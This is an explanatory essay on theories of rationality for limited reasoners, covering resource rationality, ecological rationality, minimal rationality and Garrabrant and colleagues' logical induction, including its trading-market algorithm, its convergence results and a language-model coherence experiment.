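Russell and Subramanian simulated the machine with 40 neural networks of different running times. The slower networks were more accurate, and letters arrived at random. Both the best sequence of networks and the best single network did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate the sequence did about 7 per cent better with no extra computing power. If a letter arrives while a single network is still running, the machine has no answer and must reject the letter it is holding, whereas a machine running a sequence can use the answer from a shorter network. The sequence also coped well, and outperformed the best single network, when the gaps between letters were more variable but had the same average length.

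They had assumed a particular curve relating running time to accuracy, so the 7 per cent figure is not a forecast for a real sorting office. More importantly, they could prove that a design was the best its machine could run, whereas builders of fast programs in the field had relied on trial and error.

### The best mind for a brain

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people by putting a brain, B, in place of the machine. The resource-rational mind is the one that, of all the minds B could have, gives the highest expected utility over a whole life. Since nobody can work that out, they divide life into episodes and define the best heuristic for a single judgement or decision:

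h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] }, over all heuristics h that B can carry out.

The available heuristics depend on the brain's elementary operations. People can count and recall memories, for example, but perhaps cannot apply Bayes' theorem. The first term is the expected value of the judgement or decision that the heuristic leads to, given the environment and what the person has seen and believes. In the second term, t is how long the heuristic takes and ρ is the mental resources it ties up, such as working memory. The rate λ is the value of using one unit of those resources for one unit of time on something else. The second term therefore measures the loss to the person's other decisions from having less time and attention for them.

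This version assumes that the heuristic suits the true environment, but evolution and experience reveal only part of that environment. Lieder and Griffiths therefore give another version, which averages over the environments consistent with the available information. The person doesn't have to solve the equation in either version. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved it for most decisions, and that the person follows the resulting rule. They don't expect the rules to be perfect, because those processes are also limited.

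The calculation sometimes supports a familiar shortcut. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which information is costly. The calculation can also reverse a criticism psychologists have often made, that people think too little and decide too fast. Holmes and Cohen compared people with the best trade-off between speed and accuracy on simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a field of dots is moving, and found that people gathered too much evidence before deciding.

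Some recent work applies the same standard to AI. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) draws on resource-rational analysis in a theory of how language models could monitor their own reasoning, and *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) uses it to study models that do more computation before they answer. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) offers a way to model agents that choose how much thinking to do. It also notes that AI alignment researchers have adopted resource rationality because the people they want to align AI systems with have limited cognitive abilities.

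### Rules that fit their surroundings

Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, also judge a reasoner by how well it does with the time and knowledge it has, but they reject optimisation as the standard. In their theory of ecological rationality, a rule is rational if it uses the structure of a particular environment to make good decisions. They take the idea from Simon, who compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the reasoner's abilities and the structure of the task.

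One of their rules, Take The Best, chooses between two options by checking clues in order of reliability and stopping at the first one that favours either. Someone judging which of two cities is larger might first check whether either is a capital. Suppose there are four clues, and an accurate judge would give them 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. Later clues can then never outweigh the first one that separates the cities, because together they are worth less. If an accurate judge would instead give them 8, 6, 5 and 3 points, two later clues can outweigh the first, and Take The Best will sometimes choose wrongly. We therefore need to know which kind of environment the rule is for before we can call it rational or irrational.

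Gigerenzer and two colleagues applied the same reasoning to people's well-known overconfidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions. They found that it disappeared when they drew the questions at random from a real environment instead of selecting them. A later review of more than a hundred studies supported this finding. The apparent flaw in people's thinking was therefore at least partly a product of the questions.

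Todd and Gigerenzer mainly criticize a model that the economist George Stigler published in 1961. In this model, a person looking for a used car, for example, should stop searching when the cost of looking further exceeds the benefit. To know when to stop, she would have to foresee what else she might discover, what the search would cost and what she would miss in the meantime. Todd and Gigerenzer call these "new kinds of omniscience" and argue that such a model can be more demanding than one with no limits at all. The heuristic Take The Best has a stopping rule that doesn't use costs or benefits.

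Lieder and Griffiths have an answer to this objection. Stigler's buyer has to calculate when to stop, but their reasoner only has to follow a rule that evolution or learning has supplied. The two camps therefore largely agree that people mostly use simple rules, but they disagree about what makes a rule good. Lieder and Griffiths judge a rule by how close it comes to the best that the brain could use. Todd and Gigerenzer think there is often no meaningful best, because nobody can list everything that might happen or say how likely it is. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026), which describes an AI assistant designed on ecological principles, makes the same point about problems whose optimal solution is "ill-defined".

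They also differ over why a reasoner should ignore information. In the resource-rational formula, the reason is usually that using it takes too much time or computation. Todd and Gigerenzer add that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one even when extra information takes no effort to get or use. Researchers have tested this claim by comparing simple rules with complex models.

Averaging over possible environments, as Lieder and Griffiths do, handles ordinary ignorance about which environment one is in, but it requires a list of environments and a probability for each. Somebody launching a new kind of product may have neither. Todd and Gigerenzer don't need the list, because they only have to try several rules in the environment and see which does best. But they cannot tell how much better an untried rule might be, so the best rule they tried may still be a poor one.

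### Finding the best program

Knowing that a best program exists is little help to a designer who cannot find it. The search is easy for the mail sorter. Russell and Subramanian prove that the machine should run its networks in order of quality. With 40 networks, that leaves about a trillion possible lists, and their method finds the best one in roughly a million steps. But the method requires the accuracy and running time of every network and the probability of every deadline. Nobody knows a comparable method for the chess computer. Finding the bounded-optimal player by brute force would mean testing so many programs that their number has 20 million digits, which is far harder than solving chess by working through all of Shannon's 10¹²⁰ games.

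One reply is that a designer needs to do the work only once, and the program may then make millions of decisions. A stronger reply is that V ranks any two programs, so a designer can tell that one is better than the other without knowing which program is best. But this reply gives up part of the theory. A designer who compares candidates is doing much what Todd and Gigerenzer recommend, and the maximum is only a reminder that a better program may exist.

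A designer can also have the machine learn its rules from experience. Russell and Subramanian show that if each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is accurate to within η, the resulting program is very likely to score within ε + 2η of the optimum. If both errors are one percentage point, the shortfall is very likely to be at most three points. The number of training examples needed grows fairly slowly as the permitted errors shrink. Russell and Subramanian expected later research to focus "more on questions of convergence to optimality" than on the optimum itself. So even they thought convergence mattered to the designer, although they wanted a bound on it.

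Another difficulty is that the best program depends on the machine and its surroundings. If letters came exactly every 4 seconds, the sorter with two rules should use only the quick one, because the careful rule takes 5. On a machine a quarter faster, the careful rule would take 4 seconds, and the sorter would not need the quick one. A machine that learns may not even have a settled best program. Russell and Subramanian suggest that, if its memory is too small, it will have to plan over a shorter period and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. They also proposed asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores differences in speed up to a fixed factor, partly so that results would still hold when the hardware changes.

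This dependence is a nuisance for a machine, but an engineer can look up the machine's speed and memory, whereas a researcher studying people has to decide what their limits are. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) points out that economists' models of limited reasoners generally assume some mental limitation and derive its effects, without asking what a computational procedure could carry out. In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis makes the related complaint that researchers in psychology tend to fix how the mind represents a problem, usually as a set of probabilities, and then look for the best way to approximate the ideal calculation. A different representation may make a different calculation easy, so they have solved only half of the problem. The "best" heuristic from such a study is the best of those the researchers considered.

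### A method or a claim about people

Lieder and Griffiths describe resource rationality in two ways. They write that bounded optimality, combined with reasonable assumptions about human abilities, offers "a realistic normative standard" for the mind's strategies. But they also call resource rationality "a methodological device" for turning assumptions about the mind into precise models, and say they did not design it as a new standard for assessing human judgement.

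Critics have objected that the device easily leads to the claim that people really are close to optimal. Because researchers can adjust the assumed limits, a model of a rational person may fit people who are not rational. For example, people tend to give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states outright. Somebody who misperceives the probabilities and then decides perfectly would behave this way, but so would somebody who perceives them fairly well and decides badly. The critics compare this to a person who jogs a kilometre instead of sprinting. She has adapted to her limits, but she has not necessarily found the best pace.

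Defenders of the method accept that no number of successful models could prove that people are resource-rational. They say they assume optimality because it narrows the search for explanations. This is a fair defence of the research, but it weakens the case for the view. If optimality is only a working assumption, a good fit between model and behaviour cannot show that people reason as they should. Studies that find a shortfall, like Holmes and Cohen's, are more useful for judging whether people do, provided that the researchers have independent evidence of people's limits.

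### Norms for limited inquirers

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* observes that people's limited memory and processing power are not in dispute, but philosophers disagree about how much these limits should matter to a theory of rationality. Icard defends resource rationality in what he calls a thin sense, in which being rational means acting and deliberating in whatever way best serves what is good for the agent. The theory leaves open what is good and identifies the best way to proceed given a measure of success and a set of limits. Icard also appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can", since there is little point in telling people to reason in ways they cannot. On this reading, the theory's dependence on machine and environment is not a flaw, because advice to a limited reasoner should change with the limits.

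The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Inquiry under bounds*, takes from Simon the idea that a theory of bounded rationality should be about how to find out what to believe, prefer or intend, rather than which beliefs, preferences and intentions to have. He treats inquiry as an action like any other. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, he explains that an act is right if it promotes the most value of those available. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, he says a good theory must account for trade-offs between inquiry and other activities, and for the stakes, so that people think quickly about small matters and slowly about important ones.

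As Alexandra Peláez notes in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, this goes against a common assumption that inquiry, like belief, has norms of its own. For example, a historian might leave a promising archive early to look after a sick child. If Thorstad is right and leaving was best overall, she inquired as she should have. Someone who believes in separate norms could reply that she did right as a parent but fell short as a historian.

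Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes a similar norm for AI agents. Programmers usually separate whether a result is correct from what it took to produce. Foster suggests that the quality of an agent's decision may instead depend on the information, time and resources the agent had when it decided. Those resources include money and its human supervisors' attention, and part of the agent's job is to decide how much of each to spend on making a decision.

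Bounded optimality sets a maximum for rationality, while Cherniak's much older *Minimal Rationality* (1981) sets a minimum. Cherniak asked how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires at all. In his example, Sherlock Holmes wants to know where an opponent has hidden a photograph. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to save the photograph. Holmes can predict this because he knows what she wants and believes. If having beliefs required taking every action they make appropriate, no human being would have any, so Holmes could not use hers to predict what she would do. If it required none of those actions, knowing her beliefs would not help him either.

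Cherniak's condition lies in between. A believer must attempt "some, but not necessarily all" of the actions that seem appropriate given what it believes and wants, and must not attempt too many inappropriate ones. The same goes for inferences. Someone who lives below a dam, wants to survive, and believes that it is raining and that rain will break the dam must be able to conclude that she should leave. Someone who spends her time deducing "p and p" from "p" also fails the condition, although each step is valid, because she never draws a conclusion she can use.

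This is a far lower standard than running the best program, and it allows for reasoners who know that they fall short of the ideal. Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, points out that buying a calculator makes sense only for someone who is not ideally rational. Cherniak called the fixed limits on people's mental capacities and time the "finitary predicament". He argued that more computing power would not release anyone from it, because even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would still have such limits.

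## The view that good behaviour in the limit sets the standard

Cherniak's creature with a galaxy for a computer would still have limits, but it should make fewer mistakes the longer it thinks. Some theorists build on this expectation by asking what a reasoner's beliefs would become if it could think forever. They regard a method that would still go wrong with unlimited time as unsound, however much computation the reasoner actually has. Garrabrant and colleagues have developed this idea furthest. Their theory of logical induction puts a single condition on how a reasoner's beliefs about mathematics change as it thinks.

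Garrabrant and colleagues began with seventeen properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted a reasoner's beliefs to have. They required only two: a computer must be able to calculate the beliefs, and no efficient betting strategy should be able to exploit them. Ten more then follow, which they take as evidence that the betting requirement captures part of what good reasoning is. Of the other five, one is incompatible with others on the list, two concern the efficient use of computation, which the method lacks, and two are unclear.

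### A market in mathematical statements

The bettor's ticket pays a dollar if a certain digit of pi is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a ticket of this kind, which they call a share, for every sentence φ in a formal language such as the language of arithmetic. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.10, the reasoner trades shares in φ at ten cents on day n. In the theory, this counts as believing φ with probability 10 per cent.

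The reasoner also has a slow but reliable source of theorems, called the deductive process. On day n it provides a finite list of proved sentences, and it never withdraws one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should give theorems high prices long before they appear on the list.

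The traders that bet against the reasoner are computer programs. On each day n, a trader places an order, which can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. It must compute the order in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

The order must also change continuously as the prices change. Otherwise there might be no workable price for a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders would all buy χ at 49 cents, because it would then be true, and sell it at 50, because it would then be false. If their orders change continuously, the buying and selling always cancel out at some price in between.

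On any given day, most shares have not yet paid out, so the theory assigns them a value in each plausible world. A plausible world is a way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's losses never exceed some fixed amount in any plausible world on any day, while its possible gains have no upper limit.

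Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof appears on day 20. A trader who buys one share a day never risks more than $10, and after the proof gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose it spends $5 on ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", at least ten of those shares are worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even if nobody ever proves φ or ψ alone.

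A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. This requirement is weaker than the one in the Dutch book argument, because a logical inductor only has to withstand traders with limited computation, and it can lose money to them as long as its losses stay bounded.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. It has three parts, called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

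Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b whole dollars, and prevents the trader from losing more than b in any plausible world. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 has already lost $3 in some plausible world, and today's order would lose another $4 there. Only $2 of the budget is left, so Budgeter halves the order. If the trader's original orders would ever have lost the full b, Budgeter cancels all its later orders. A trader that would never have lost that much is unaffected.

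TradingFirm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one. To list them, it pairs every program with every polynomial and cuts a program off when it exceeds the time its polynomial allows. The k-th trader starts on day k, so there are only finitely many to run on any day. Each trades with every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on at once, and TradingFirm adds up the orders, giving the k-th trader with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The third trader with a $2 budget, for example, has a weight of 1/32. Since a trader with budget b can lose at most b dollars, the whole firm can lose at most

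Σ b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ = 2 dollars, summing over all k and b.

If any trader could win without limit, so could the firm, because 1/32 of an unlimited sum is still unlimited.

MarketMaker searches for prices at which the firm's order for the day cannot make money. Such prices can be found by raising the price of every share the firm would buy and lowering the price of every share it would sell, while keeping each price between zero and a dollar. Because the order changes continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it gains nothing in any world. MarketMaker finds fractions close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar over all days.

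For example, at a price of p, one trader with a weight of 1/2 buys 0.9 − p shares in φ, and another with a weight of 1/4 buys 0.3 − p shares (a negative number means selling). Their weighted orders cancel out at p = 0.70, which is the average of 0.9 and 0.3 when 0.9 counts twice as much.

The firm always wins less than $1, so no trader in it can win without limit, and the prices satisfy the criterion. The proof also limits how much each trader can win. Since the firm's other traders together lose at most $2, the k-th trader with budget b wins less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. This is about $98,000 for the tenth trader with a $5 budget, and about 10³² dollars for the hundredth with the same budget.

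### What the prices learn

Most theorems about logical inductors have the same kind of proof. One assumes that the prices lack some good property and describes a trader who could then exploit them. No trader can exploit a logical inductor's prices, so the prices must have the property.

Convergence is the simplest example. The price of every sentence eventually settles down to a limit. Suppose instead that the price of φ keeps moving, falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents, and owns one full share by the time it reaches 40. It starts selling when the price passes 55 cents, and has sold everything by the time it reaches 60. Every purchase is at least five cents below 50 cents and every sale at least five cents above, so after trading a total of V shares the trader has at least

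0.05V − 0.50

dollars in cash. Any part of a share it still holds is worth something or nothing, but never less than nothing. The trader is therefore never more than 50 cents down in any world, and because the price keeps swinging, V and the winnings grow forever. This is exploitation, so the price must settle after all.

The trader buys and sells gradually to satisfy the continuity rule, and it holds at most one share to limit its losses. A trader that bought ten shares at the first dip, a hundred at the second, a thousand at the third and so on would profit every time, but it would not count as exploiting the market because its possible losses would have no limit.

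The algorithm's cap on winnings also limits the number of swings. If this trader is the hundredth on the list, the price can go back and forth between 40 and 60 cents up to roughly 10³² times. There is no limit on how long the price can stay near 40 cents between swings.

The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of every theorem tends to a dollar, and the price of every sentence the axioms refute tends to zero. If φ and ψ exclude each other, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. If it were three cents lower, a trader could buy "φ or ψ", sell φ and ψ separately, and gain about three cents a day without risk once the deductive process had proved that they exclude each other. A logical inductor thus approaches the logical omniscience that probability theory requires from the start.

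Garrabrant and colleagues do not regard this as the main attraction. A program that priced every sentence at zero until it found a proof would also price all the theorems correctly in the limit. They care more about what happens before the proofs arrive, and their central result there is called provability induction. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a list of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time, however long the proofs are. Then

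Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

Suppose a program runs for longer as its input grows and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that its outputs are always among these. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write, but proving it may require running the program on n. If the deductive process takes 1 day to settle the first case, 10 days for the second and 100 for the third, it will take 10⁹⁹ days to settle the hundredth. For all large enough n, the inductor still prices the n-th case close to a dollar by day n. The proof of this result uses a trader that buys a share whenever the day's sentence costs less than, say, 95 cents, waits for the sentence to be proved, and buys again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who checked some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results and could then trust others before he had proofs.

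A related theorem deals with lists of alternatives of which exactly one is true, such as the ten possible values of a digit. The prices of the alternatives approach a total of one dollar, even if the inductor cannot tell which is true. On a list of such questions, a logical inductor can be certain of two incompatible answers only for a limited number of days. Coherence in the limit alone does not rule out this mistake in the meantime.

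The last of the main theorems justifies the bettor's ten cents, at least for a long enough list of digits. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, whose fourth value has more digits than there are atoms in the universe. No trader can compute these digits in time. Suppose also that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite selection of the positions in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The inductor's price for "the n-th of these digits is a 7" then tends to ten cents. If it kept falling to eight cents, a trader could buy at that price and collect a dollar on a tenth of the shares, gaining two cents a share on average. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi meet this condition. A proof that pi is normal would not be enough, because normality concerns the whole expansion, of which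 these positions are a tiny part.

### No deadline for believing a theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". One reason is that users cannot choose which questions it works on. For example, a mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) cannot make it spend its time on sentences relevant to the conjecture. The algorithm has no counterpart to the rules for choosing computations that Hay and Russell studied.

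Another reason is that the theorems give no date by which good behaviour must begin. Someone could replace the prices with nonsense for any finite number of days, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε.

To see why, suppose such a function, f(φ, ε), existed. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second tries ever larger whole numbers b and ever later days, looking for a day after f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and, by the definition of f, the second never does.

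If φ is not a theorem, the search for a proof goes on forever, but the search through the prices succeeds, because the price of an unprovable sentence tends to a limit below a dollar. If it tended to a dollar, the price of the sentence's negation would tend to zero, and a trader could spend 50 cents on a share in the negation when the price fell to 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell to 25 cents, and so on. For a total of a dollar, it could buy any number of shares, all of which pay out in some plausible world. If the price of φ tends to 97 cents, for example, then by the time b reaches 50 the search is for a price of 98 cents or less, which it will find.

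One of the two searches therefore always ends and gives the right answer. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem, so no such f exists.

This result holds for every logical inductor over a theory strong enough to describe computer programs, so better programming cannot avoid it. It is less damaging than it first appears, because mathematicians who simply search for proofs don't know when to give up either. If a computable function bounded the length of each theorem's shortest proof, one could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by checking every proof up to that length, and no algorithm can decide this for such a theory. The result still allows deadlines for narrower classes of sentences, such as claims about particular digits of pi, for which one can say in advance how long the calculation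 will take.

### How long is a day?

The polynomial-time limit in the definition of a logical inductor applies only to the traders, and the algorithm itself is slow. On day n it has to run n traders, and since the powers in their polynomial time limits have no maximum, its running time eventually exceeds any polynomial. Budgeter then has to check orders in every plausible world. If the orders mention 100 unrelated sentences, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such worlds, the same as the number of entries in the doctor's table for 100 facts. MarketMaker finds its prices by trying one set of fractions after another. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends on the sequence in which the algorithm tries traders and fractions, but they describe it as "abysmal".

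Some of this slowness is unavoidable, because an inductor must do computations that its traders don't have time to do. If a trader had time to compute the day's prices itself, it would not need to respond to them continuously. It could work out whether χ would cost less than 50 cents, then buy or sell accordingly and gain at least 50 cents each time.

Garrabrant and colleagues also chose polynomial time partly for convenience, because combining polynomial-time programs gives another polynomial-time program. They note that slower-growing limits would produce "dumber" inductors that run faster. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice "rather arbitrary" and shows that renumbering an inductor's days can change the class of traders it withstands. If we keep only the prices of any logical inductor on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the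 n-th day kept is day 2^(2ⁿ), and renumber those days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the result is a logical inductor that withstands even traders whose running time grows exponentially. A trader that takes exponential time under the new numbering takes only polynomial time under the old one, because the old day numbers are so much larger. A "day" in this theory therefore has no fixed length in clock time, so a bettor with ten seconds cannot tell which day she is on.

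### Extending the standard to decisions

A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to an agent that makes a series of decisions. In each round the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. Hypotheses replace the traders. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward.

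The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the limit. Second, it must test any hypothesis that infinitely often promises more reward than the agent expects, by following that hypothesis's recommendations in an infinite series of test rounds. It can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those rounds fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

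Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure payment of x, which varies from round to round, or a ticket that pays 1 if the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ is a 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment, with a promised reward of exactly x. The agent receives x whenever it tests this hypothesis, so it cannot go on rejecting it and must come to expect at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket, with a promised reward of 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable in the time available, the ticket pays 0.50 on average in the tests, so the agent must come to expect at least 0.49, and by the same reasoning at least 0.499, and so on. Since the agent's estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, it has to earn the larger of x and 0.50. It can do that only by taking the ticket when x is below 0.50 and the payment when x is above 0.50, in all but a vanishing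 share of rounds.

The theory also handles a choice that defeats a logically omniscient agent, one that knows everything its program implies. The first option gives a reward of 0.50. The second gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. Such an agent would know which option it was about to choose, and would then prefer the other. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to choose the first option and to expect no more than 0.50.

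Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent, like a logical inductor, cannot run within the time limit set for the programs that serve as its hypotheses. If it could, one hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because testing it means choosing what it recommends. With no grounds for rejecting the promise, the agent would have to expect a reward of 1 in nearly every round, however little it was earning.

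Oesterheld and colleagues ask only for good behaviour in the limit because they hold that there can be no theory of how to make the best use of ten hours on a particular computer for every problem, or of what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent must learn to bet evenly on remote binary digits of pi, but it need not do so "out-of-the-box". Bounded optimality does not provide such a theory, since the best program depends on the environment and Russell and Subramanian had no general way to find it.

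### What an impractical method is for

Garrabrant and colleagues did not design logical induction for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction rather than with the fast approximate methods that engineers use to calculate probabilities. Solomonoff's predictor uses every computable hypothesis, gives more weight to simple ones, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. No computer can run it, although it has a bound on its total error and logical inductors do not. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers nevertheless often use the same pattern, in which a program combines many predictors and gives more weight to accurate ones and less to complicated ones. The researchers hope that logical induction will provide a similar pattern for reasoning about logic.

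The comparison only moderately supports their hope. It shows that an impractical ideal can resemble good practical methods, but the people who designed those methods may have found the pattern without drawing on Solomonoff's work.

Logical induction adds something to the pattern, because a trader can profit without predicting anything. If φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar without knowing what φ means. In this way, many small programs that can each spot one kind of mistake can improve a set of beliefs that none of them could have produced.

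Garrabrant and colleagues also want a standard against which to judge approximations. They accept that practical systems will use heuristics, but expect such systems to be easier to make reliable if engineers can relate the heuristics to a method known to behave well in principle. In theoretical work, a logical inductor could replace the all-knowing reasoners of economics and game theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that can read each other's programs, where each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. With a fixed amount of computation, such an agent either finds the proof or doesn't. If it used a logical inductor, it could estimate how likely the other agent is to cooperate, and revise that estimate while it searches for a proof.

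In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues suggested choosing a limited subject and a set of very fast traders, finding prices that roughly satisfied those traders, and testing whether the prices were logically consistent in practice. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) did something similar with language models. Its traders are limited by how many statements they can bet on at once. Some bet on pairs, such as a statement and its negation, and others on triples, such as two premises and a conclusion. For any fixed number of statements per bet, a computer can check in polynomial time whether a model's probabilities allow a sure profit, but checking for complete coherence is far harder.

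Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The models' probabilities were already close to coherent when they answered questions in a single format. But bets on negations, and on the same question in different formats, produced sure profits of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. A trader would make 15 cents, for example, by selling half a share in a claim priced at 70 cents and half a share in its negation priced at 60 cents.

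Training a model against such traders reduced their profits on negations about a hundredfold. In half the runs, however, the model's probabilities became uninformative. A model can protect itself from bets on negations by giving every statement a probability of 50 per cent, but those probabilities are useless. Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for poor calibration, which solved the problem without making the model less accurate at its tasks. A test without traders showed that the traders produced the improvement across formats, while the penalty alone produced part of the improvement on negations. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent but also almost totally confident on most questions, so some of the apparent success was overconfidence. The training did nothing to stop models from stating falsehoods.

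This working design borrows the idea of a limited trader from logical induction, so it supports the claim that ideal methods can suggest practical ones. It is weaker evidence that the limit matters, because Dragonevskiy doesn't rely on any of the limit theorems. The measure of incoherence comes from older work on Dutch books and applies to a finite set of statements that one can check today.

### Whether anyone can approximate the criterion

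If we use logical induction as a standard for heuristics, we assume that a practical algorithm can come close to it, and the criterion may be too strong for that. Engineers can replace a smooth curve with a finite number of points and calculate how large the error might be. Nobody has a comparable method for logical inductors, which have to withstand every polynomial-time trader. The algorithm still has to run a trader that it gives a tiny weight, and a trader that it leaves out may be able to win without limit.

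The digits of pi show how much the criterion requires. A program can compute the n-th digit in time polynomial in n, so it can also list true statements about the digits in order. By provability induction, the inductor's price on day n for the correct n-th digit must therefore approach a dollar as n grows. The inductor can't keep pricing a 7 at ten cents in every position until it computes the digit, though that might seem sensible because the digits look random. The requirement is reasonable for this list, because the inductor has ample time on day n to compute the digit. But it must meet a similar requirement for every other list of true statements that a program can write out in polynomial time, however unimportant the list is.

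Some researchers accept this objection and build on logical induction anyway, because they want to understand intelligent reasoners and do not need to run the algorithm. Logical inductors can have accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, which is valuable in game theory, where each player has to model other players who are modelling it. The algorithm also shows how two reasoners can differ without either being irrational. Any order of traders produces a logical inductor, but the traders near the top of the list have far more influence on the early prices. Because a new trader joins every day, the algorithm can also take up ideas it did not start with, whereas a Bayesian who initially gives the true hypothesis a probability of zero can never come to believe it.

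One possible remedy is to require protection only against traders that are simple by some measure. The inductor would then not have to learn many of the lists that nobody cares about, but every theorem would need to be rechecked. The proof of convergence, for example, works only if the inductor is still protected against the trader that buys below 45 cents and sells above 55.

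## Whether convergence tells a reasoner anything about now

The trader that buys below 45 cents and sells above 55 forces a logical inductor's prices to settle eventually, but it cannot ensure that they are reasonable on any particular day. Critics of convergence guarantees in general likewise argue that a guarantee about only the limit has no bearing on anything a reasoner with a finite lifetime will ever do.

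The complaint has a short proof. Call a property of an infinite sequence of answers a limit property if changing finitely many answers never affects whether the sequence has it. Suppose a reasoner gives N answers in her lifetime, however bad. Take any sequence with a limit property and replace its first N answers with hers. The new sequence still has the property, because only finitely many answers have changed. So any N answers can begin a sequence that has the property.

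Garrabrant and colleagues prove that being a logical inductor is a property of this kind. In their example, someone sets every price to zero on the 23rd day. A trader can then get a thousand shares in known theorems for free and gain $1,000, but the criterion rules out only unlimited winnings.

To prove the general result, suppose some trader could exploit the ruined prices. A new trader could store the ruined prices for the first 23 days in its program, use them to work out the orders the old trader would have placed, and place those orders against the original prices. The ruined and original prices are the same from day 24, so the two traders' results can differ only over the first 23 days, and by no more than a fixed amount. If the old trader wins without limit, the new one does too, which is impossible because the original prices belong to a logical inductor. The same proof works for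 the first 23 billion days, because a program can store any finite list of prices.

On the 23rd day the ruined inductor gives "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of zero. This breaks Cromwell's rule, a maxim of statistics that reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. Unlike a Bayesian, a logical inductor always recovers from such a mistake, but the recovery can take arbitrarily long.

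### Reichenbach and the straight rule

Philosophers had argued about the same difficulty decades earlier, in a debate over induction, the practice of inferring what we have not observed from what we have. David Hume asked in 1739 what grounds we have for such inferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Problem of Induction*). Past experience supports them only if we assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is itself in question.

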